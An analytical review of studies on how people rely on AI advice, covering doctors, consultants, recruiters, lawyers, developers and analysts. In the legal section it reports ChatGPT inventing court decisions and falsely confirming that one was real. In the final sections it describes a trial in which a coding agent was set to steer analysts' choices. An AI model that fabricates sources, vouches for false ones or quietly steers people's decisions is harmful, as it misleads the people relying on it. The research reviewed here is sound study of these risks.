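Participants may have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong. Nobody had told the participants that it was wrong. If they expected a chatbot to get film trivia right three times in four, using its answers was reasonable, and an average confidence of 76 is about what that expectation would produce. The expectation had some basis, since GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the questions right, though all three failed the hardest one. In Lee and See's terms, the participants may have had a fair idea of how good chatbots are in general and failed to adjust it to these questions.

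In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants without AI got about 28% right when no money was at stake, compared with 9% for those with AI, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. The experiments don't show what happens when advice is usually right, which the researchers list as an open question. In that case, answering more often could be an improvement.

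### Letting a model answer, or checking its answer first

In Gor and colleagues' tournament, an agent could answer some questions for the team before the players saw its answer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Players could prevent this by muting the agent for the rest of the game. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. Teams muted an agent at the best moment only 9% of the time, and 73% of their decisions came too late. Some delay was unavoidable because the best moment is clear only in hindsight, and players had to see an agent make mistakes before they had a reason to mute it.

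On other questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. An agent chosen at random was right 59% of the time, and a perfect choice between the two agents' answers would have been right 78% of the time, so teams that saw the agents' answers did better than either the teams or the agents alone.

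In the published version of the paper, Gor and colleagues report low rates of error in these decisions, with 3.7% under-reliance and 1.5% over-reliance. One reason is that in about half of all cases the team had no first answer or little confidence in it, and it then adopted an agent's answer 96% of the time.

Under-reliance was far higher, at 60.7%, when the team's first answer was wrong and one agent gave the same wrong answer. The team then usually kept its answer, even though the other agent was right. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the team may also have simply followed the majority, since two of the three answers matched. That would be sensible if the team and both agents were equally reliable and made independent errors. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the same three answers to people who had not given any of them. If those people also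 chose the majority answer, the players' attachment to their own view would not be needed to explain the result.

Teams got better at using the agents. When the two agents disagreed, players' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. The players soon learned whether each answer was right, an advantage that most people who delegate work lack.

### Counting the same evidence twice

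Agreement between a person and a model is strong evidence only if they reached their answers separately. Suppose a doctor starts out thinking that a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not. A scan favours the disease by 3 to 1, but her own examination points against it by 5 to 1. Together they give odds of 3 to 5, a 38% chance of disease. An AI that has seen only the scan reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour. If she treats this report as new evidence, she counts the scan twice and gets odds of 9 to 5, a 64% chance. She then wrongly concludes that the patient probably has the disease, even though the AI summarised the scan correctly.

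This mistake is called correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when it would make an AI's advice harmful. In November 2026 the same group of researchers extended the theory and applied it to data, in a paper led by Dingwen Kong of MIT. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe a person who ignores the overlap completely and decides between two options by calculating

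combined evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

Evidence is measured in logarithms of odds, so adding it is the same as multiplying odds. The number β is the person's trust, where 1 means taking the AI's evidence at full weight. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In this model, some AI systems will make the person less accurate whenever

λ > 1 − β/2

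When a person fully trusts an AI's advice, it can make their judgment worse if they already have more than 50% of the AI's evidence. This happens with weak systems, which mostly repeat evidence the person has and add little. With 90% overlap and full trust, the AI must have at least 80% as much evidence as the person before its advice helps. If the person gives the AI only half weight, that threshold drops to 60%, so distrust can partly protect people from double-counting. With full trust and 90% overlap, the AI does better alone than the two do together once it has about 7% more evidence than the person.

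Kong and colleagues tested the theory on ChatBench, an existing set of experiments in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. In the 2,199 cases analysed, the workers' accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with the AI. Workers helped by GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time. Workers helped by Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

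MIT's own news article, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), presents harm from double-counting as a key finding, but that harm is a result of the theory. The experiment found instead that workers underweighted the AI's evidence, giving it only about 29% of the ideal weight. At that level of trust, the formula predicts harm only if the overlap is above 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so the experiment was very unlikely to find that harm. The data also ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but could not show how much of it they took into account.

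The 29% figure may also overstate workers' distrust of the AI. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by running each model up to 50 times on each question and counting how often it was right. A worker saw only one response and couldn't know that the model got that question right, for example, 49 times in 50. Giving the response less than the ideal weight could therefore reflect missing information as much as distrust.

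A simulation partly supports this reading. When a worker and the model disagreed, Kong and colleagues replaced the worker's choice with the output of a rule, which picked the answer more likely to be right given the worker's stated confidence and the model's measured accuracy on that question. For GPT-4o, the rule picked the model's answer in 92% of disagreements, while workers picked it in 70%, and the rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. For Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Workers could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule ignored, and they apparently used it to reject some bad answers. Kong and colleagues suggest applying the same analysis to radiologists, who may share much more evidence with an AI because both examine the same image.

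## How often do doctors follow wrong advice from AI?

Researchers measure how often doctors follow wrong advice by giving them cases with known answers and comparing their judgments with and without AI. Some researchers write the advice themselves and make part of it wrong on purpose, while others use a real system and study its mistakes. In both designs, average accuracy depends on how much of the advice is wrong, so it can hide what doctors do when the advice is wrong.

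*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a well-known 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The AI was simulated and used no language model. The researchers chose its 40 suggestions, 12 of which were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
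|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists' average accuracy works out at 62%, with 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. If only 2 had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, their average would have been 77%, even though they would still have misjudged four in five of the cases with wrong advice.

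The table compares cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice, and nobody rated the mammograms without advice. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore combines the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of a helpful one. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right alone, for example, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right advice raised it by 20. Experience protected radiologists somewhat, but even the very experienced ones misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong advice.

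### Does training in AI protect doctors?

In a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had already had training in AI. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes how one group received error-free recommendations from a language model and the other received some erroneous ones. The physicians could choose whether to use the model, which the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists as ChatGPT-4o. The protocol, which has the same title, lists an enrolment of 50, and the graders did not know which group each physician was in.

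According to Sánchez, the erroneous advice misled physicians despite their training. But both groups could consult a model, so the trial measures the harm from errors compared with error-free advice. It can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no model. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

### Better on average, worse when the model is wrong

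*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions without advice, for a total of 736 decisions across the group. After each answer, the physician saw the answer of CORA, a system built on Llama-4 Scout, and the passages from guidelines and a textbook that CORA cited as evidence. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers did not plant CORA's errors, and the invitations did not mention that some of its answers would be wrong.

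Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and only one got worse. Chanda and colleagues also report the counts needed to calculate accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
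| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%, 95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%) and switched to a wrong one in the other 17. In another six decisions, physicians gave up a right answer even though CORA agreed with it, which looks more like a slip or second thoughts than reliance.

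The physicians used some judgment about when to follow CORA. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 decisions, or 64.3% (56.9% to 71.4%). This made them nearly twice as likely to switch from a wrong answer to CORA's right one as from a right answer to its wrong one.

In the remaining 61 of those 171 decisions, the physicians did not adopt correct advice. They lost far more right answers this way than through the 17 harmful switches. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right 644 times instead of 608. Under-reliance was the more common failure in this sample, although the paper's title emphasises false reliance. Multiple-choice questions can't show which of the two would do more harm in a clinic.

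### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Physicians kept a right answer against CORA's wrong advice in 23 of 25 decisions where they judged that no cited passage supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 where they judged that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug, and so make the answer look checked, without containing the evidence that settles the question.

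Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is observational. Their abstract describes physicians' resistance as falling from 92% to 34.8%, which suggests that the citations weakened it, but these percentages come from different decisions, and nobody assigned good and bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Some may have accepted the answer because a passage seemed to support it, while others may have seen support in the passage because the answer had already convinced them. The researchers call for experiments that vary the answer and the citations separately.

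The overall improvement has a similar weakness. Every physician answered alone first and then with CORA, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the question again. The study also left out more than half of the original questions because the search system had not found enough evidence for them. GPT-5 with the same search system answered 93.0% of the remaining 2,207 questions correctly. It would presumably have given physicians fewer wrong answers than Llama-4 Scout did, but Chanda and colleagues did not test physicians with it.

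### Doctors who would have made the same mistake anyway

A doctor who sees an AI's wrong diagnosis from the start may make the same mistake by coincidence, rather than by following the advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how often such coincidences happen. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a tool built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed the doctor possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the tool ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

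The tool's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it. In 29 of these (57%), the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was the same wrong one. When the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 (40%). Doctors would therefore probably have made many of the 29 matching errors without seeing the suggestion.

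After allowing for differences between doctors and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues estimated that showing doctors a wrong suggestion increased their agreement with it by 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 3 points to an increase of 37, so the true effect could be large or zero. The evidence that the tool helped was stronger. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and seeing the tool's suggestions raised the chance that at least one diagnosis was right by about 12 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 23).

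The benefit seemed to come from the harder cases. In the hardest quarter, doctors with the tool did 44 points better than those without it, and in the easiest quarter they did 8 points worse. This could mean that a wrong suggestion does most harm when a doctor would have found the answer alone. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined the easy cases as those that doctors without the tool had got right. Each case had only about three attempts without the tool, so some cases will have looked easy because those doctors were lucky. Another group of doctors would probably do worse on them, with or without a tool. The researchers treat this result as a hypothesis. Medsys AI, which makes the tool, is among the authors' listed affiliations.

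### What the 7% in pathology means

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too little tumour. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an estimate from an AI. The AI, an image-recognition system with no language model, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

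Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was correctly above or below 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 cases, an expert was correct alone but incorrect with the AI, whose own estimate was also incorrect. They divided these 38 cases by all 560 estimates made with the AI and reported an "automation bias rate" of 7%.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the expert was already wrong or the AI was right. Wrong advice could overturn a correct judgment only where the expert had been right and the AI wrong. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were, but if there were 140, for instance, the rate among them would be 27%. The 7% therefore can't be compared with the 35% of decisions in which physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one.

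Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without the AI. People who estimate percentages by eye do not always give the same figure twice, and a small change can move an estimate of 26% across the threshold. Measuring this would have required some experts to repeat the task without the AI.

On average, the AI still brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth. But it was associated with 38 harmful changes across the decision threshold and 29 helpful ones. Average accuracy can improve while decisions get worse, because a small error near the threshold can change a decision even when a large correction far from it does not.

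Half of the estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown. The number of harmful changes was the same with the countdown as without it, at 19 in 280. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with 19 widely scattered cases on each side, this difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, because it draws on nearly all of the estimates. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

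More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as in Dratsch's study of radiologists. Rosbach and colleagues point out that relying on it less could also lead experts to ignore accurate advice.

### Right advice that doctors don't use

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found almost no benefit from giving physicians GPT-4. The trial randomly assigned 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to work on written cases with either access to GPT-4 or conventional resources only. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial estimated that it outperformed the physicians with conventional resources by 16 points, slightly less than the 18-point difference between their scores.

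The trial tested access to a model, not the response to a particular piece of advice, so it doesn't establish that the physicians saw good advice and rejected it. A physician who asked GPT-4 a narrow question may never have received the answer it gave when it worked through the whole case. The score also covered the physicians' reasoning, not just their final diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues offer more direct evidence of under-reliance, since their physicians all saw CORA's answers and still rejected 61 correct ones.

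Sánchez concludes from this trial that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but notes that the evidence is limited to a single study. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, cite two more favourable trials. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician. Physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial. Bokov and colleagues also report that, in meta-analyses from 2026, language models improved clinicians' performance on several diagnostic measures on average, but the results varied widely and publication bias was a substantial risk.

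### A chatbot in working hospitals

All of these language-model trials used written or simulated cases. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied real consultations at two hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist as usual or to talk to a chatbot first, with or without help from staff. The chatbot, PreA, ran on a model identified in the paper as "GPT-4.0 mini". It asked about symptoms and history, then wrote the specialist a report that included one to three possible diagnoses. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report.

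Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the PreA chatbot alone, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. To test whether the specialists were just adopting the chatbot's conclusions, Tao and colleagues trained a program to tell the specialists' notes on patients who had used PreA from their notes on other patients, and it did hardly better than chance. The specialists also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in each group. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of text from the model.

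Copying the report into the notes would have been difficult anyway, because the researchers had the specialists read it on the patient's phone to prevent this. A specialist could still accept the suggested diagnosis and reword it, and comparing writing style or the number of diagnoses would probably miss that. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said PreA was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 listed its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. This suggests the reports had some influence.

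The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 67% of the cases examined. The two disagreed in at most 6%, and in most of the rest the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. Agreement would be high if both were usually right, but also if the specialists deferred to the chatbot's report. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how often the chatbot was wrong and what the specialists did in those cases, which Tao and colleagues did not measure. Their trial is evidence against copying, but it does not show how often doctors follow wrong advice.

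### From test cases to patients

How often AI causes mistakes depends on how often it is wrong as well as how often doctors follow its wrong advice. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study misjudged about 80% of the cases with wrong suggestions. At that rate, they would misjudge 240 of every 1,000 cases after wrong advice if the system were wrong in 30% of cases, as in the experiment, and 8 if it were wrong in 1%. Radiologists working alone would also have misjudged some of these cases, so the AI would cause fewer mistakes than this.

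This calculation assumes that doctors would respond to a rare error as they do to a common one, which may not be true. When almost a third of the suggestions are wrong, an attentive doctor has a good chance of noticing that the system is unreliable. A doctor who has seen hundreds of good suggestions has less reason to check the next one, so experiments with many planted errors could underestimate how often doctors would follow rare errors. Only a trial with realistic error rates could measure this effect, and it would need very many cases to include enough errors.

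Other features of these experiments probably exaggerate the danger. Chanda and colleagues told physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and the simulated patients in Spain could not have scans or laboratory tests. A real doctor can order a test, examine the patient again or change the diagnosis if the treatment doesn't work. Doctors may also take more care when a mistake would harm someone. But a later examination helps only if the doctor still has a reason to do one, and a doctor who wrongly accepts that a mole is harmless may not ask the patient to come back.

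Mammography is one of the few fields where researchers have studied both planted errors and routine care. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening supported by AI (not a language model) or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no higher. Radiologists may have followed some wrong advice from the AI, but overall, screening with it clearly detected more cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

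Short experiments also can't show how doctors change after months of using AI. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Because the study compared two periods, something else could have caused the decline. If the AI did cause it, doctors who use these systems for years may become less able to recognise wrong advice.

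The language models in the trials by Qazi, Chanda, Cusacovich, Goh, Tao and their colleagues all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may give wrong advice less often, but doctors may be no better at spotting it. To measure how well doctors spot it, a hospital would have to record each doctor's judgment before the advice appears, the advice itself, the final decision and the diagnosis that later tests confirm.

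## What do studies of consultants, recruiters, lawyers, programmers and analysts show?

Later tests can often show whether a doctor's diagnosis was right. In other professions, people may discover a mistake within minutes, after years, or never. This affects how people check a model's work and what researchers can measure.

### Two early field experiments

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* is the best-known experiment on language models in office work. In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. A peer-reviewed journal published the study in March 2026 (HBS AI Institute, 2026), when GPT-4 was already three years old.

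In Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), some consultants developed a new product and planned its launch, a job with 18 parts. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without it. Other consultants worked on a business case that required them to combine a spreadsheet with interviews, which the researchers had designed to make the AI fail. Of the consultants without GPT-4, 84.5% got the case right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it.

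The share of consultants who answered correctly was 84.5% without AI and an average of 19 percentage points lower with it. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that consultants with AI were "19 percent less likely" to be right, but the relative fall was 23%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Most consultants could solve the problem alone, so some of those with GPT-4 must have missed an answer they would otherwise have found.

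The other experiment tested what happens when the AI gets better. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and judge the applicants' mathematical ability. Some recruiters received recommendations of varying quality from an algorithm. According to an account that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, the applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so the researcher knew their scores but the recruiters could not easily guess them.

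Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, writes in Big Think that they spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations more readily and did not improve with practice. Recruiters with the worse AI stayed more critical and got better at using it. Mollick sees the same pattern in the consultants' mistakes. This is plausible, but the consultants all used GPT-4, so their experiment could not test whether a better model would have made them less careful.

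### Why a better system can get less checking

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which people put in less effort as the AI improves, because they gain less from it. A simplified example shows how this can lower accuracy. Suppose a mistake costs $100, checking one recommendation takes $8 of a recruiter's time, and a check catches 60% of mistakes. A check is worthwhile if it saves more than $8 on average.

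| | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from a check | $12 | $6 | $3 |
| Does the recruiter check? | Yes | No | No |
| Mistakes left per 100 recommendations | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of mistakes and checking | $1,600 | $1,000 | $500 |

Halving the AI's error rate from 20% to 10% raises the number of mistakes from 8 to 10, because the recruiter stops checking. At a 5% error rate, mistakes fall below 8 even though nobody checks. So a better AI lowers accuracy only over a certain range. In this example, the combined loss from mistakes and checking time still falls with each improvement, because the time saved when the recruiter stops checking outweighs the extra mistakes.

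Now suppose the recruiter bears only half of the $100 cost of each mistake, and someone else bears the rest. A check on the weakest AI then saves her $6, less than it costs her, so she skips it. That leaves 20 mistakes and a total cost of $2,000, which is $400 more than if she had checked. In much consequential work, mistakes also harm people other than the person who decides whether to check. For example, an applicant who loses a job through a careless rejection has no influence over how long the recruiter spends on the résumé.

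People may also stop checking without any such calculation, because their attention drifts when nothing goes wrong. The recruiter study predates today's language models and covered only one kind of judgment, so it can't show the error rate at which either effect would start with a modern system.

### Fabricated citations in court

A legal citation is among the easiest outputs to check, because a lawyer can look up the decision. Lawyers have still filed many citations to decisions that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers submitted a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. One of the lawyers who submitted the brief had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

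In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief without checking the citations. About nine of the 27 citations contained errors, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. The retired judge overseeing the dispute wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or at least interested him, until he looked up the decisions. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Later that year, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over fabricated citations, reasoning that fines were not deterring anyone.

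Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material fabricated by AI. It contained around 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by the end of the year. Many of them involve people who represented themselves and had no legal training.

These counts can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. The database also leaves out fabrications that they caught before filing, that nobody noticed, or that no court mentioned. The growth in cases is just as hard to interpret. If twice as many people used AI and courts became twice as likely to notice and write about a false citation, the count would quadruple even if models fabricated citations just as often as before and lawyers checked them just as carefully.

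The cases show that people can fail to make even an easy check. They provide less evidence about subtler mistakes, such as citing a real decision that doesn't support the argument, which a lawyer has to read the decision to find.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 127 law students did six legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database and passes the results to a language model. Both tools made the students more productive on most of the tasks. Students using o1-preview produced more fabricated material than students without AI, while those using Vincent AI produced about as much as students without AI. This suggests that giving a model access to real sources can prevent much of the fabrication. But the participants were students who had no client, and o1-preview dates from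 2024.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers find many of a model's mistakes quickly, because faulty code often crashes or fails a test, but they may still misjudge how much the model helps them. METR tested this in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

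Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

The developers were experts, had just done the work and had no obvious reason to overrate the tools. But they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI. METR could estimate that only by comparing many tasks done with and without it. Someone who regularly delegates work has no such comparison, and may remember the time the model saved more easily than the time spent waiting for it or correcting it.

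The slowdown was found among skilled developers working on their own code with models from early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported on a later trial that began in August 2025. For developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new participants, the estimate was 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

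METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. The trial therefore missed tasks where AI helps most. METR thinks developers probably gained more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

If the true saving is now near 20%, a developer who has believed that figure since 2025 is now right only because the tools improved. The first trial is therefore still evidence that people can misjudge their own productivity by about 40 points, however the tools have changed since.

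### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A randomized trial published by Herdağdelen and colleagues in October 2026 deals with decisions that have no right answer, whereas in all the cases above someone could in principle establish one. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused what, each analysed a dataset with Claude Code. They were advising a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend a subsidised advisory service to all its farms or close it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%. Each analyst had to submit an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

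Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four decisions the analysts made before reaching that estimate, along with the recommendation. The last column comes from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

| Decision | First option | Second option | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare | 92% |
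| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Every farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only the enrolled farms | 81% |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option without distorting the data, and had to concede if the evidence went against that option.

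On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If the four decisions were independent, about 55% of the analysts would have followed the agent on all four, against 6% by chance.

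Many analysts had already taken a side when the agent gave its opinion. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched in 60% of cases where the agent disagreed with them and in 6% of cases where it agreed. The 6% is a baseline, since people sometimes change their minds for other reasons. The trial's own estimate of the difference is 53 percentage points.

Both options were always defensible, so the 86% measures deference rather than error and can't be compared with the rates at which doctors accept wrong diagnoses. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a convincing and sound argument does not mean giving up independent judgment. That is fair for any single analyst, but across all fifty, a coin flip decided which option the argument favored. If the analysts had held firm views of their own, their knowledge and values should have led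 more of them to resist it.

The trial also doesn't show that people defer more to an AI than to each other, because it had no group in which a human colleague argued firmly for one option. Such a colleague might have had a similar effect.

### How the choices reached the recommendation

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closing it. The trial's main analysis estimated the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid reports that an analysis that did not adjust for participants' characteristics gave p = 0.037, and that both p-values come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, so the direct effect could plausibly be due to chance.

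By then the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so the agent's opinion had less influence on them. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The measured effect was 23 points, but it too was uncertain (p = 0.110).

The estimate depended on the earlier choices. For example, if yield per hectare rose by 5% but yield per unit of cost rose by only 2%, the choice of measure would determine whether the service met the board's threshold. An analyst could then reject the agent's advice on the recommendation and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely.

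An unplanned analysis supports this. Coin flips had determined which way the agent leaned on the analytical decisions, and those leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

The sample is small for this kind of finding, because four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, which leaves about three analysts for each. Even if the leans had no effect, a rule that looked up the most common recommendation for each outcome in the same data would be right about three times in four. The 82% is therefore impressive only if the prediction used a simpler rule or was tested on new data. The mechanism is plausible even without this result, since the analysts did follow the agent on the choices that produced their numbers.

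### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those who answered the survey rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced the analysts who gave it the leading role. Analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the rest.

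When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A reader of such a report would see a reasoned choice by a qualified analyst and no sign that half the agents had argued for the opposite choice.

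It is less clear what the analysts believed, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. People who have been persuaded will naturally give the reasons that persuaded them, and may not mention where they first heard those reasons, so the 15% figure doesn't show that the other analysts were hiding the agent's role or were unaware of it.

Experts have misjudged what influences their decisions before. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

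Experience did not clearly help in the analysts' trial either. 凤凰网 reports that none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. The trial had 50 participants, most of whom followed the agent most of the time, so it was unlikely to detect anything but a large difference.

### Limits of the trial

The researchers made the agent's preferences stronger than usual so that they could measure the effect. An ordinary assistant might present both options evenly, or mention its preference only if asked, and analysts might then follow its preference less. The trial covered one invented task, and its outcome affected no real farm.

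Anthropic ran the trial on its own product. The main finding does little to promote that product, but no independent group has yet replicated it or run the same trial with other companies' agents.

The trial also compared the 50 analysts who used an agent with another 11 who worked without one, but this comparison deserves little weight. The 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. 凤凰网 presents these figures as a benefit of AI, but the 11 had chosen to work without an agent, and they had less experience on average, as Mediafax points out. Either fact could explain part of the gap. An agent may well prevent coding mistakes while also steering the choices that have no right answer, but the trial used random assignment to test only the steering.

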